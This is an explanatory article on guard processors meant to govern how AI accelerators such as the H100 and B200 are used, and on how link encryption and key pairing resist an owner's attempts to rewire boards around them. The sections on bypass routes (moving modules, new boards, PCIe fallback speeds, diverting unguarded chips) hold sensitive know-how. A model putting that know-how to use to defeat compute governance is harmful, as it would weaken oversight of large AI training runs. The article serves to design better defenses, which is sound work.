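# Rewiring AI accelerator boards to bypass a guard processor, and how link encryption prevents it

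## The guard processor and the links it watches

A guard processor, or guard, is a security chip that checks or controls the use of an AI accelerator. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU, together with the memory in its package. Some proposals for governing AI put a guard on the data links of every accelerator, so that a regulator or treaty partner could trust claims about what the chips have been doing, or so that the guard could block work that breaks an agreed rule. But the owner has physical access to the hardware, and with good equipment might rewire the circuit board so that the links bypass the guard. The accelerator would then run as if it had no guard. One answer is to encrypt the links. The rewired accelerator may still work, but it cannot read data from the devices around it, and those devices reject the data it sends. This protection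 depends on which links are encrypted and which chip holds the keys.

### What an accelerator needs from outside

An accelerator has no disk, and its working memory is empty when it powers up. So a host processor, the general-purpose chip that runs the server, has to send it programs (called kernels) and data, then collect the results. Training a large AI model also takes many accelerators, because a single chip would take too long. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators for its largest Llama 3 model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 56 days to train its V3 model (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Each accelerator in such a run handles part of the work and continually exchanges intermediate results with the others.

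All of that traffic crosses a handful of links, so whoever controls the links controls how the chip is used. An accelerator with no working links sits idle, and one whose links reach only the host can work on small jobs but cannot join a large training run. This control isn't total, because a guard on the links cannot directly monitor the arithmetic inside the chip. A chip that already holds a program and its data can also keep computing for a while after someone cuts it off, although nobody can use the results until they leave the chip.

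An Nvidia accelerator has two main data links. PCIe, the standard high-speed connection inside computers, usually joins the accelerator to the host processor and other devices in the server. NVLink, Nvidia's own faster connection, joins accelerators to each other. Traffic to other servers goes through a network card, also called a network interface controller, which is normally connected by PCIe.

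The links differ greatly in speed. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. A modern network card handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. Newer accelerators move more data, but memory is still by far the fastest path and the network the slowest. A guard placed closer to the chip therefore has to keep up with more data.

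Nvidia's NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 accelerators that work almost as one machine. The version Petrie and Aarne describe uses Blackwell-generation chips and has 18 compute trays. Each tray holds two boards, and each board carries two accelerators, one host processor and two network cards. NVLink connections run from every compute tray to NVLink switches in separate trays, so any accelerator in the rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Optical cables connect the network cards to a "backend" network that joins many racks. A separate "frontend" network reaches the internet and stored data, and a third, slower network lets operators monitor the machines.

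Board designs vary. On these boards, the host processor and the accelerators are connected by a chip-to-chip version of NVLink rather than PCIe. Anyone designing a guard has to account for every path on the actual board, because one missed path is enough to bypass the guard.

### The flexHEG proposal

The best-developed plan for such a guard is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It combines a guard with a secure enclosure, a casing that reveals or reacts to tampering. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), came up with the original concept. It became public in August 2024 through a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, and a longer interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, published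 in April 2025.

The memo's first requirement, the one relevant to rewiring, is that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, unless the attempt permanently disables the device. The second requirement is flexibility, meaning that the rules can be changed without new hardware, because nobody can say today which rules will matter in ten years.

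Taken literally, the first requirement is extremely demanding, and later work on the proposal has relaxed the conditions around it. Dalrymple originally envisioned a device that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules alone, with no software bugs and no possibility of tampering. No authority would need to know who owned it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview volume of the 2025 study, concluded that this was probably out of reach for early versions, because a chip cannot measure malicious intent and nobody could justify that much trust in a mechanism before it had seen wide use. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues therefore expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

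That concession changes what a guard has to achieve. If inspectors visit and only need to verify what the chips did, it may be enough that nobody can bypass many guards without leaving traces. But traces won't stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught, so enforcing rules on that owner requires the bypass itself to fail.

The guard sits between the accelerator and everything else, so the accelerator's traffic passes through it. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues list what the guard could do with this traffic: verify where incoming data came from, encrypt outgoing data so that only the intended recipient can read it, block data that should not leave, and monitor the instructions going into the accelerator. From this it could produce signed statements about the work, such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train", without revealing the model.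 It could also block all traffic when a license expires. The guard would receive new rules as software updates and accept them only if enough of the parties entitled to approve them had signed.

Counting computation shows why the guard needs to be on the data path. A rule might cap how many arithmetic operations may go into one model. Thousands of accelerators contribute, so the guard on each one needs a record of the work done on the others. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne sketch, every guard keeps a log with one entry for each accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. It attaches this log to everything it sends, and the receiving guard merges it into its own.

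The separate entries prevent double counting. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would be 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. The log is small, at roughly 30 megabytes for a million accelerators. But the scheme assumes that data always travel with their log. If two accelerators have even one fast connection that no guard covers, they can combine their work without a record of it.

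### The interlock

The component on the data path is called the interlock. The 2024 memo described it only as a point that executable instructions have to pass before they can load into the accelerator. The interim report of the same month, by Petrie and colleagues, proposed that all information entering or leaving the chip could pass through the guard. In Petrie and Aarne's 2025 design, the interlock is the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator, and the guard can read or block whatever crosses it. The interlock may be part of the guard chip or a buffer that the guard controls. Either way, it divides the wiring into an inner link between the accelerator and the guard, and an outer link between the guard and the rest of the system.

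The main advantage of an interlock is that the accelerator can stay a black box. Accelerator designs are trade secrets and extremely complex, and a foreign government has little reason to trust what such a chip reports about itself. If the guard handles every byte the accelerator receives, nobody has to rely on the chip's reports of its inputs. To check the accelerator's computations, the guard could recompute a random sample of the results and compare them. Petrie and Aarne suggest a guard powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, which means it would need roughly 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power. A black-box design should also be easier to adapt to new accelerators, and it requires less from the companies that design them.

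Against this stands the cost of keeping up. A device that only takes measurements can be slow, but an interlock slows everything behind it if it falls short, and each faster generation of accelerators may need a faster interlock. Encryption adds to the load. Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate for the H100, assuming about 75 basic operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

(900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3%

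Protecting all NVLink traffic would therefore take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for traffic between the chip and memory. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits would be more efficient, so encrypting the external links seems practical. A cheaper interlock could leave encryption to other hardware and only read the buffer, but the protection would then be only as good as the guard's control over that hardware.

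The interlock's appeal depends entirely on the guard being the only path for the accelerator's traffic. This lets the guard ignore the accelerator's internals. If someone rewires the links so that some traffic bypasses the guard, it can still accurately report what passed through it while the real work is done over the links it doesn't monitor.

### Where a guard can sit

A guard could sit almost anywhere between the accelerator's circuitry and the data-center network. The main positions differ in what traffic passes through them and in what an owner would have to do to separate the guard from the accelerator.

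| Position | Traffic that crosses it | What separation would take |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator's own die | All external links, and possibly memory traffic | Altering the chip itself |
| Chiplet (a small separate die) in the same package | The links that leave the package, possibly memory traffic | Work inside the package |
| On the accelerator module, the small board that carries the accelerator | PCIe and NVLink, if the designer routes both through it | Board-level rework of the module |
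| On the server board | Whichever links the board routes through it | Board-level rework, or moving the accelerator to another board |
| In the network card | Traffic between servers, but not NVLink traffic within a rack | Another network card, or another route out of the server |

Security improves toward the top of the table. Signals that stay inside a chip are much harder to tamper with than signals on a board. A guard on the die is also made on the same production line as the accelerator, so nobody can divert a batch of chips before the guard goes in. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) takes this furthest, with thousands of redundant security blocks spread through the accelerator, so there is no single guard to disconnect.

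A guard off the die is mostly more practical. A guard on the die needs the accelerator's designer to cooperate, and it cannot help with chips that already exist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to get such a change into all the leading designs, and then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop mattering for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts in earnest.

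A separate guard chip is also easier to trust. An accelerator's design is large and closed, so outsiders would have to take the manufacturer's word for what a guard inside it does. A separate chip can be small and simple, with a published design, and inspectors can check random samples against that design. The same guard can also work with several makes of accelerator. Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip in 2024 for these reasons, but in the same passage they named the major drawback, which is that someone who intercepts accelerators in the supply chain, or tampers with them later, could end up with unrestricted chips. A footnote gives the exception. If the accelerator is cryptographically paired with its guard, so that it cannot operate without that particular one, then removing the guard gains nothing. This exception is important because the accelerator itself must hold a key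 and enforce the pairing, which requires the involvement of the accelerator's designer.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to put a guard. Cards are replaceable, they already contain processors and encryption hardware, and large operators already treat them as a security boundary. Amazon's Nitro system uses its cards to isolate customers' virtual machines from one another, and Amazon fits its own cards in NVL72 racks. But the 72 accelerators in an NVL72 exchange data over NVLink without going through a network card, so a guard on the card covers the rack as a unit and cannot observe what the accelerators do among themselves. That may be good enough for rules about very large clusters, but it would not catch a forbidden job that fits in one rack.

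Some designs place the guard outside the data path. It could plug into a spare PCIe slot and read the accelerator's memory, or it could measure power consumption. Such devices are the easiest to add, but they can't block data going to or from the accelerator. An owner can defeat one by feeding it false readings or unplugging it, without rerouting the accelerator's links. These guards can therefore support inspections but cannot enforce much on their own.

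### Keys, tags and sessions

Encryption begins with a secret key that two devices share. Suppose one wants to send the other the four bits 1011. Both use the key to generate the same random-looking stream of bits, say 0110. The sender flips each data bit wherever the stream has a 1, which gives 1101, and sends the result over the wire. The receiver flips the same bits back and recovers 1011. Someone listening to the wire sees only 1101, which could stand for any four-bit message if they don't know the stream.

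Hiding the data does not stop an attacker on the wire from changing it. If the attacker flips the second bit and passes on 1001, the receiver decrypts this to 1111 and cannot detect the change. Authenticated encryption solves this by adding a tag, a short value that the sender computes from the whole message and the key. The receiver computes the tag again and compares the two. Without the key, an outsider has only a minuscule chance of guessing a matching tag, so the receiver rejects any message that an outsider made or altered. The usual algorithm for fast links is AES-GCM, which works much as in this example but with far longer streams. Each message must use a new number, called a nonce, so that the stream never repeats. A single repeat can expose secrets that protect the link.

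Two devices can use public-key cryptography to agree on a shared key. Each device has a pair of matching keys, and it publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. These operations are too slow for hundreds of gigabytes per second, so devices use them briefly at the start to agree on a session key, a temporary secret key that then protects the traffic.

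Petrie and Aarne use these parts in their scheme for forming clusters. To send data to guard B in another server, guard A first looks up B's public key, either in a table stored on the device or by asking an outside authority, which can also refuse permission. A then generates a random session key, encrypts it with B's public key and sends it to B, which decrypts it with its private key. From then on, A sends its data under authenticated encryption. If an owner rewires another accelerator, C, to bypass its own guard and connects it to the same wires, C receives A's traffic but can't decrypt it. If C sends data under A's name, the authentication tags don't match and B discards the data.

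C could also invent a session key and send it to B, as A did, because B's public key is available to anyone. B therefore needs proof of who is sending the key, such as a signature made with A's private key or a certificate from the authority. Petrie and Aarne's outline makes the receiving guard's check on the sender optional, but the check seems necessary against rewired accelerators.

The example also assumes that the keys are in the guards and that C has none. If the designer had put the keys in the accelerators instead, C would still have had its key after the rewiring, and B would have accepted C as a legitimate member of the cluster.

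### What exists in late 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly shown a working guard that controls both the PCIe and the NVLink traffic of a data-center accelerator. The 2024 memo set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. When the interim report came out, a proof of concept was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of which was for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues meant it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet their security requirements. By April 2025 there was a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution, which helps distinguish kinds of workload, but the prototype is not an interlock.

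Assessments from 2026 are consistent with this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip designed so that even the hardware's owner cannot read them, as still needing research and development before they could be used for governance on accelerators. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of what existing security features can already do, but it also finds that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware. A company is, however, working on the enclosure half of flexHEG. In a recruitment notice for TamperSec, jonathan h describes casings for AI hardware meant to stop people from disabling governance mechanisms, among other purposes.

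The closest commercial product is in the network-card position. NVIDIA now puts a BlueField-4 processor in every compute tray of its Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the Blackwell rack. NVIDIA (2026) says its security software on that chip can enforce rules on network and file access at up to 800 gigabits per second. Sentry followed in October, and NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a way to monitor AI agents and contain them from an isolated hardware layer. A separate processor that enforces rules on traffic at full network speed is therefore now an ordinary product, but it is designed to protect data-center operators from intruders and misbehaving software. A flexHEG guard has to hold against the operator, who can open the server and change the wiring.

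## What it takes to rewire an accelerator board

To bypass a guard, an owner must connect the accelerator to a host processor or another accelerator by a working electrical path that avoids the guard. Removing the guard is easier than creating this path. With an interlock, the accelerator's data wires end at the guard, so removing it leaves the chip with no links. The new path has to carry signals well enough for the devices at both ends to start the link and keep it running without constant errors. The chip still needs everything else its board supplies, such as power, cooling and clock signals.

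There are four broad routes. The table puts the easiest first, assuming that the owner wants the links at full speed.

| Route | Guards it gets around | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting accelerators before anyone fits a guard | Any guard that joins the accelerator late in the supply chain | Getting hold of the accelerators |
| Moving a plug-in module to another carrier board | Guards on the server board or in the network card | Finding or building a carrier with the right connections |
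| Moving the chip to a newly designed board | Guards on the accelerator module as well | Designing the board without Nvidia's documents |
| Reconnecting lines on the original board | Guards on the module or the server board | Keeping dozens of very fast signals clean |

None of these routes gets around a guard on the accelerator's own die. But Petrie and Aarne say that a guard added to existing hardware may be easier to decouple from the accelerator than a built-in one. As a defense, they suggest retrofitting a secure enclosure, which the owner would have to get through before working on the board.

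### Moving the module

The H100 comes either as a card for a PCIe slot or as a module that plugs into a larger carrier board, usually alongside seven others. In both forms, the data links run through connectors. If the guard is on the carrier or elsewhere in the server, the owner can unplug the accelerator and plug it into a server that has no guard, without soldering anything.

Unguarded carriers are easy to find today, because the servers sold so far have no guards. That supply would eventually run out, especially if a new generation of modules used a different connector, and then the owner would have to build a carrier. A carrier that provides only PCIe is fairly simple to design, but adding NVLink makes it much harder, because in these servers the NVLink wires run to switch chips on the carrier. NVIDIA's switch for the H100 generation has 64 ports with four pairs of wires each, or 256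 pairs per chip. NextPCB, a circuit-board manufacturer, calls this switch "one of the most demanding components a PCB engineer will encounter".

Putting the guard on the accelerator module closes this route if both PCIe and NVLink pass through the guard, because the guard then moves with the accelerator. An owner who wants to separate them has to modify the module itself, and the difficulty of that depends mostly on the number of wires and the speed of their signals.

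### Counting the wires

Fast links use differential pairs, which are two wires that carry the same signal with opposite voltages. The receiver looks only at the difference, so noise that hits both wires cancels out. For the H100 generation, NVIDIA gives a rate of 100 gigabits per second for each pair and two lanes per NVLink. Each lane has one pair in each direction, so a link has four pairs and carries 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. NVIDIA gives 900 gigabytes per second as the H100's NVLink total, from which the number of links follows:

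900 ÷ 50 = 18 links

18 links × 4 pairs = 72 pairs for NVLink

16 lanes × 2 pairs = 32 pairs for PCIe

An H100 therefore has 104 pairs, or 208 wires, for its two main data links. On boards that join an H100-type chip to Nvidia's Grace host processor, the chip-to-chip link adds 180 unpaired data wires.

The speed of each wire pair matters more than the number of pairs. NVLink uses four voltage levels instead of two, so each step of the signal, called a symbol, carries two bits. At 100 gigabits per second, a pair sends 50 billion symbols per second, each lasting 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Signals cross a circuit board at roughly half the speed of light, or about 0.15 millimeters per picosecond, so they travel about 3 millimeters in the time one symbol lasts. A line 10 centimeters long therefore carries more than 30 symbols at once.

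PCIe tolerates rewiring better. On the H100, it runs at 32 gigabits per second per lane, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink4 NVSwitch at Hot Chips 34*, and sends one bit per symbol. Newer accelerators tolerate rewiring less well. The networking vendor FiberMall says in *GB200 Interconnect Architecture Analysis* that the Blackwell-generation B200 has the same 18 links of four pairs, but with twice the rate on each pair.

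| Link | Wire pairs | Rate per pair | Duration of a symbol | Distance traveled in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, PCIe | 32 | 32 Gb/s | 31 picoseconds | 4.7 mm |
| H100, NVLink | 72 | 100 Gb/s | 20 picoseconds | 3 mm |
| B200, NVLink | 72 | 200 Gb/s | 10 picoseconds | 1.5 mm |

These figures are for links at full speed, which an owner may not need. PCIe devices negotiate a speed and a number of lanes when they start up, and they can fall back to a single lane at the standard's original 2.5 gigabits per second. That takes only two pairs of wires, and each symbol then occupies about 6 centimeters of wire, so careless wiring degrades the signal far less. The connection would carry about 250 megabytes per second, enough to fill an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory in a little over five minutes. That is fast enough for running a trained model that fits on one chip, but too slow for training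 a large model, because the accelerators would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from each other.

Signal quality therefore protects much better against unguarded training clusters than against unguarded single chips.

### Added wires and new boards

At full speed, a signal on a wire behaves like a wave, and part of it reflects wherever the path changes shape, such as at a rough solder joint or where a wire lifts away from the metal layer beneath it. These reflections interfere with later symbols. With four voltage levels, the gap between neighboring levels is a third as large as with two, so a smaller reflection can turn one value into another.

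Small errors in length matter too. If one wire of an NVLink pair is 1 millimeter longer than the other, the two halves of the signal arrive a third of a symbol apart. A leftover piece of the old line can be worse. If 1.5 millimeters of it still hang off the new path, the signal travels to the dead end and back, 3 millimeters in all, and returns one symbol late. Where the data alternate quickly between high and low, this echo cancels much of the signal.

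Passive copper cable can carry 100 gigabits per second per pair for about two meters and 200 gigabits for about one meter, according to Doubleword's *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, so distance alone is not the obstacle. But factories build these cables to tight tolerances, with the same cross-section all the way along. A few centimeters of hand-soldered wire could easily carry a worse signal than two meters of factory-built cable.

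Then there is the number of joints. To reroute all 72 NVLink pairs with added wires, someone would have to attach 144 wires at both ends, which makes 288 joints per accelerator. If 999 joints out of 1,000 turn out well, the chance that all 288 do is

0.999²⁸⁸ ≈ 75%

so a quarter of the accelerators would have at least one bad joint. If 99 out of 100 turn out well, only about 6% of the accelerators would come out without a fault. A bad joint need not ruin the whole chip, since the other links may still work. But the technician has to repeat the full job for every accelerator, and a training cluster needs thousands.

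A newly designed board avoids most of this. The designer chooses the width and spacing of every line, matches the lengths within each pair, and leaves no dead ends. Simulation software can predict signal quality before anyone makes a board. The factory then makes as many identical copies as the owner wants. If a line has to run far, the designer can add a retimer, which Doubleword explains is a chip that decodes the bits and sends out a fresh signal. The hard work is designing the board, which happens once. After that, each further accelerator only needs its chip moved to a copy of the new board.

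That design work is considerable, because the designer has to know what each of the chip's many contacts does and how to supply the chip with power. PCIe is an open standard with commercially available parts, but NVLink is proprietary, which, as ServeTheHome notes, lets Nvidia dictate how systems are built around it. Any NVLink switches on the new board would probably have to be taken from other Nvidia systems.

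Guard designers should also consider an intermediate option, in which the owner replaces the guard with a small factory-made circuit that joins each incoming line to the matching outgoing one. This circuit would be short and precise, so the arguments against loose wires mostly do not apply to it. Whether it works depends on the guard's layout, particularly whether the lines on its two sides correspond. A guard that relays every lane unchanged is the easiest to replace this way.

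### Nvidia's forum reply on tapping NVLink

In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked about a related attack in which someone with physical access reads NVLink data in an operating mode that leaves it unencrypted. A respondent, apparently from Nvidia staff, said this was possible but described practical obstacles. Because NVLink is proprietary, an analyzer that can decode it may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the board and its lines to insert the analyzer. This might disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

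This reply is about eavesdropping, but an owner who wants to reroute the links faces different obstacles. The owner needs no analyzer, because the Nvidia chips at both ends already handle the protocol, and there is no victim who might notice errors. Modifying the board is a bigger job, though. An eavesdropper may learn something useful from a few pairs and can tolerate gaps in the recording, while a rerouted link has to carry its traffic reliably for weeks.

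### Who can already do this work

People who can take accelerators apart and put them back together are available for hire, most visibly in China. US export rules bar Nvidia from repairing or replacing restricted chips there, so independent firms do it. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes around a dozen of these firms. They mostly repair H100s, but also older A100s and other chips. Some had been running around the clock for years, and industry sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

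One company in Shenzhen had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it moved into AI chips in late 2024. By mid-2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800). It could test repairs under realistic conditions in a room that held up to 256 servers. A second company, which had switched from renting out accelerators to repairing them, said it could repair up to 200 a month for about 10% of the original price. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was a "nonstarter", but the demand for repairs suggests that some customers do so anyway.

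Together these two firms could handle 700 chips a month. If moving a chip to a new board took no longer than a repair, which is a generous assumption, they could convert 2,048 accelerators, as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, in about three months. But the repair figures cover everything from fans and software tests to circuit board faults, and BNN Bloomberg does not break them down. The firms also offer memory repair, but this may well be for other types of chip, because an H100's memory is inside the package, where work is far more delicate than on a board.

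Gaming cards provide better evidence for the new-board route. Schräer (2026), in *China*, describes videos of a professionally run workshop that takes apart new GeForce RTX 5090 cards from several brands. The workers remove the graphics and memory chips, solder them onto custom-made boards, and add a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit into one AI server. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards* reports a factory-scale operation in which robotic arms extract the chips and automated equipment places and solders them. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* described the same kind of conversion for the previous generation of cards.

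Some workshops rebuild cards with more memory than the original had. One RTX 5090 rebuilt with 96 gigabytes, three times the normal amount, sold for less than $4,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. That price covers the card, the extra memory and the labor, so the rebuilding must be cheap.

In these conversions, the new RTX 5090 board has to provide 512 data lines between the graphics chip and its memory, each running at 28 gigabits per second. A new H100 board would not need memory lines, because the H100's memory is inside the chip package. But it would need lines for NVLink, which the RTX 5090 lacks, each running more than three times as fast as an RTX 5090 memory line. The designer would also have less existing knowledge to draw on. Nvidia's partners make RTX 5090 cards under many brands, so knowledge of those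 boards is widespread, while far fewer companies have worked on the H100 module.

The evidence is thinner for data-center chips. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation across several Asian cities, found independent repair shops that salvage chips from the dead boards of export-controlled products. One man they met considered it routine to take a graphics chip off its board and give it fresh solder contacts. Moving the chip therefore looks like a solved problem. The real test would be an H100 on a home-made board with working NVLink, which none of these reports describes. A state or a large company could probably build such a board, but the work would be in engineering it, which existing repair shops have not shown they can do.

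### Guards inside the package

If the guard is inside the accelerator's package, moving the package to a new board doesn't bypass the guard, because it moves with the package. Petrie and Aarne list three such positions for an interlock, namely the die, a separate chiplet, and the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory.

Rewiring PCIe and NVLink would not bypass a guard built into the accelerator's memory, because almost all the data the accelerator works on passes through that memory. To remove the guard, the owner would have to replace the memory stacks inside the package with ordinary ones, which are hard to make and come from only a few companies. But current memory of this type has little or no programmable logic, so this kind of guard would require a new generation of memory.

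If the guard is on the die, Petrie and Aarne think an attacker would likely need advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rebuild connections on a chip at microscopic scale. Chip companies use these machines to debug their designs, but the work is slow, and the attacker has to find the right connections among billions of transistors. None of the repair and rebuilding businesses described above works at that level. A guard on a chiplet is harder to bypass than one on the board but easier than one on the die, because the wires that join the chiplet to the accelerator are much finer than those on a board but are not inside the die.

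### Accelerators that never get a guard

An owner can also avoid the electronics work by obtaining accelerators before anyone has fitted a guard. An accelerator goes from the chip factory through packaging, module assembly and server assembly before it reaches a data center, and the owner could intercept it at any step before the guard is fitted. Petrie and Aarne note that guards fitted after manufacture may need additional supply-chain security. Petrie and colleagues had suggested random inspections to secure the supply of guards and enclosures, but the bare accelerators would need at least as much attention.

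Accelerators are being diverted despite export controls. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes how Bloomberg traced one rack of restricted GB300 chips to the server maker Gigabyte Technology. *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, from Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who estimate that up to 1.5 million accelerators have been smuggled. The upper estimate would be enough for more than 700 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

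These cases involve finished servers and racks, so they are limited evidence about guards. If guards had been fitted during module assembly, the smuggled servers would have contained them, and the buyers would still have had to remove them. If guards were to be added on arrival at the data center, the same smuggling routes would have delivered thousands of unrestricted accelerators. The later a guard is fitted, the more companies handle the accelerator without one, and the less the difficulty of rewiring matters. Fitting the guard during module assembly shortens the time an accelerator spends without one, but only pairing would make a diverted chip useless.

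## Where the encryption sits and who holds the keys

An owner who rewires an accelerator has to connect it to at least one of three things: a host processor with no guard (an ungoverned host); another rewired accelerator, which can take on part of a training run; or an accelerator or other device whose own guard is still in place and working (a governed peer). By connecting to governed peers, a rewired accelerator could join a cluster that inspectors believe is fully guarded.

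Encryption can block some or all of these connections, depending on which links it covers and who approves the keys. The table shows whether a rewired accelerator can exchange data with each kind of partner under four arrangements. The results apply when the owner has made good electrical connections and has not extracted a key from any chip.

| Arrangement | Ungoverned host | Another rewired accelerator | Governed peer |
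|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption on the outer link only, with the keys in the guards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Encryption engines on the accelerator die, with keys that the devices agree among themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the peer's guard blocks partners that can't prove they have a guard |
| Links that the accelerator opens only with its own guard's authorization | No | No | No |

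### What outer-link encryption blocks

Without encryption, any device that follows the link's protocol can join the link. The guard on a governed peer can read the incoming data but cannot verify that it came through another guard. A rewired accelerator could send its results with an empty computation log, and the receiving guard would count that work as zero.

With outer-link encryption, the guards hold the keys and encrypt everything that travels between them. The inner link, from accelerator to guard, stays unencrypted, so existing accelerators need no keys or changes. But an accelerator also works just as well without its guard. The owner can connect it to an ungoverned host or another rewired accelerator, and the link will work normally because both ends send unencrypted data. The rewired accelerator loses access only to governed peers, because communicating with them requires keys that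 are inside the guards.

Outer-link encryption forces the owner to rewire more accelerators, because rewired ones can't work directly with governed ones. Suppose a rule limits a training run to the work of 1,000 accelerators, and an owner with 2,000 wants to use them all. Without encryption, the owner could rewire 1,000 and let them feed unrecorded results to the other 1,000. With it, the owner has to rewire all 2,000. That doubles the work and gives inspectors more to find, but the resulting cluster has the full computing power of all 2,000.

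The owner may also lose access to data. In their overview of flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that only specific guarded devices can decrypt them. A rewired accelerator could not run such a model. This matters to an owner who wants to use another party's model but does not affect one who trains a new model on its own data.

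The "No" in the table covers only direct links between a fully rewired accelerator and a governed peer. If a guard sends readable results to an ungoverned host, ordinary software can copy them to a rewired accelerator and copy the answers back. The guards therefore need rules about what may leave in readable form, and they have to treat incoming data without a valid log as being of unknown origin. They can't refuse all such data, because the system has to take in training text.

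An owner could also rewire only some of the links. If nine of an H100's 18 NVLink connections still run through the guard and the other nine lead to rewired accelerators, the chip can pass data between the guarded and rewired clusters. The guard would still authenticate traffic on its nine links but couldn't monitor the other nine. If it recomputes samples of the accelerator's work, it might detect results that the recorded inputs couldn't have produced. Using fewer unguarded links would be slower but might be harder to detect.

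### Keys that the devices agree among themselves

Moving the encryption engines onto the accelerator die protects against someone who listens on the wires, because readable data then never leave the chip over its links. It doesn't prevent a bypass, because the engines and the accelerator's identity key stay with the accelerator when it is rewired. If the owner connects the chip to a new device, the two run the key exchange as designed and get a fresh session key.

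Whether the accelerator would reject any partner depends on whether it checks the partner's identity. Many devices check identity through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry body DMTF. One side opens the exchange, and the other proves its identity by signing an unpredictable number with its private key. The *SPDM Specification* allows key exchanges in which only the responding side proves its identity and others in which both sides do.

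In a server, the host normally starts the exchange and checks the device. Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023), a white paper on how protected virtual machines can establish trust in the hardware they use, mostly covers this kind of check. It reserves checks by the device on the host for "some special use case". The usual check verifies that the accelerator is genuine but tells the accelerator nothing about the host. An ungoverned host can skip even this check, because its owner already knows where the accelerator came from.

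Checks in both directions would help only if they tested whether the accelerator's guard had approved the connection. A manufacturer's certificate shows only who made the device. Two rewired H100s, for example, would each pass a test for being a genuine H100. The most permissive of Intel's example policies accepts any device whose certificate comes from a listed authority. An accelerator using such a policy might reject a homemade device, but it would accept a certified host that the owner had bought.

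Encryption can weaken even a guard that nobody has bypassed, if the guard doesn't have the key. *PCIe Security*, by michaeltien8901, describes two modes of PCIe encryption. One protects a single link, and the other protects traffic from end to end, through any switches on the way. If an accelerator and a host set up end-to-end encryption and the guard between them has no key, the guard can still count the bytes and cut the connection, but it can't read the data. The owner could then hide a forbidden job without changing the wiring.

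### Which secret the attacker lacks

Encrypting the accelerator's links requires both the guard and the accelerator to hold the session key, because the accelerator has to decrypt what it receives and encrypt what it sends. If only the guard held the key, the accelerator would exchange unencrypted data with anything connected to it, as in the outer-link arrangement.

The accelerator therefore needs some means of recognizing its guard, and circuitry that keeps the data links closed until it has done so. One option is to store the guard's public key on the accelerator. Each time the system starts, the two chips would then go through four steps:

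1. The accelerator generates a nonce, here a large random number for one-time use, and sends it to the guard.
2. The guard signs a reply that includes the nonce, its contribution to a new session key, and the partner or link that it approves.
3. The accelerator checks the signature with the stored public key. If the check fails, the links stay closed.
4. Both chips work out the session key, and the accelerator accepts only messages that this key protects.

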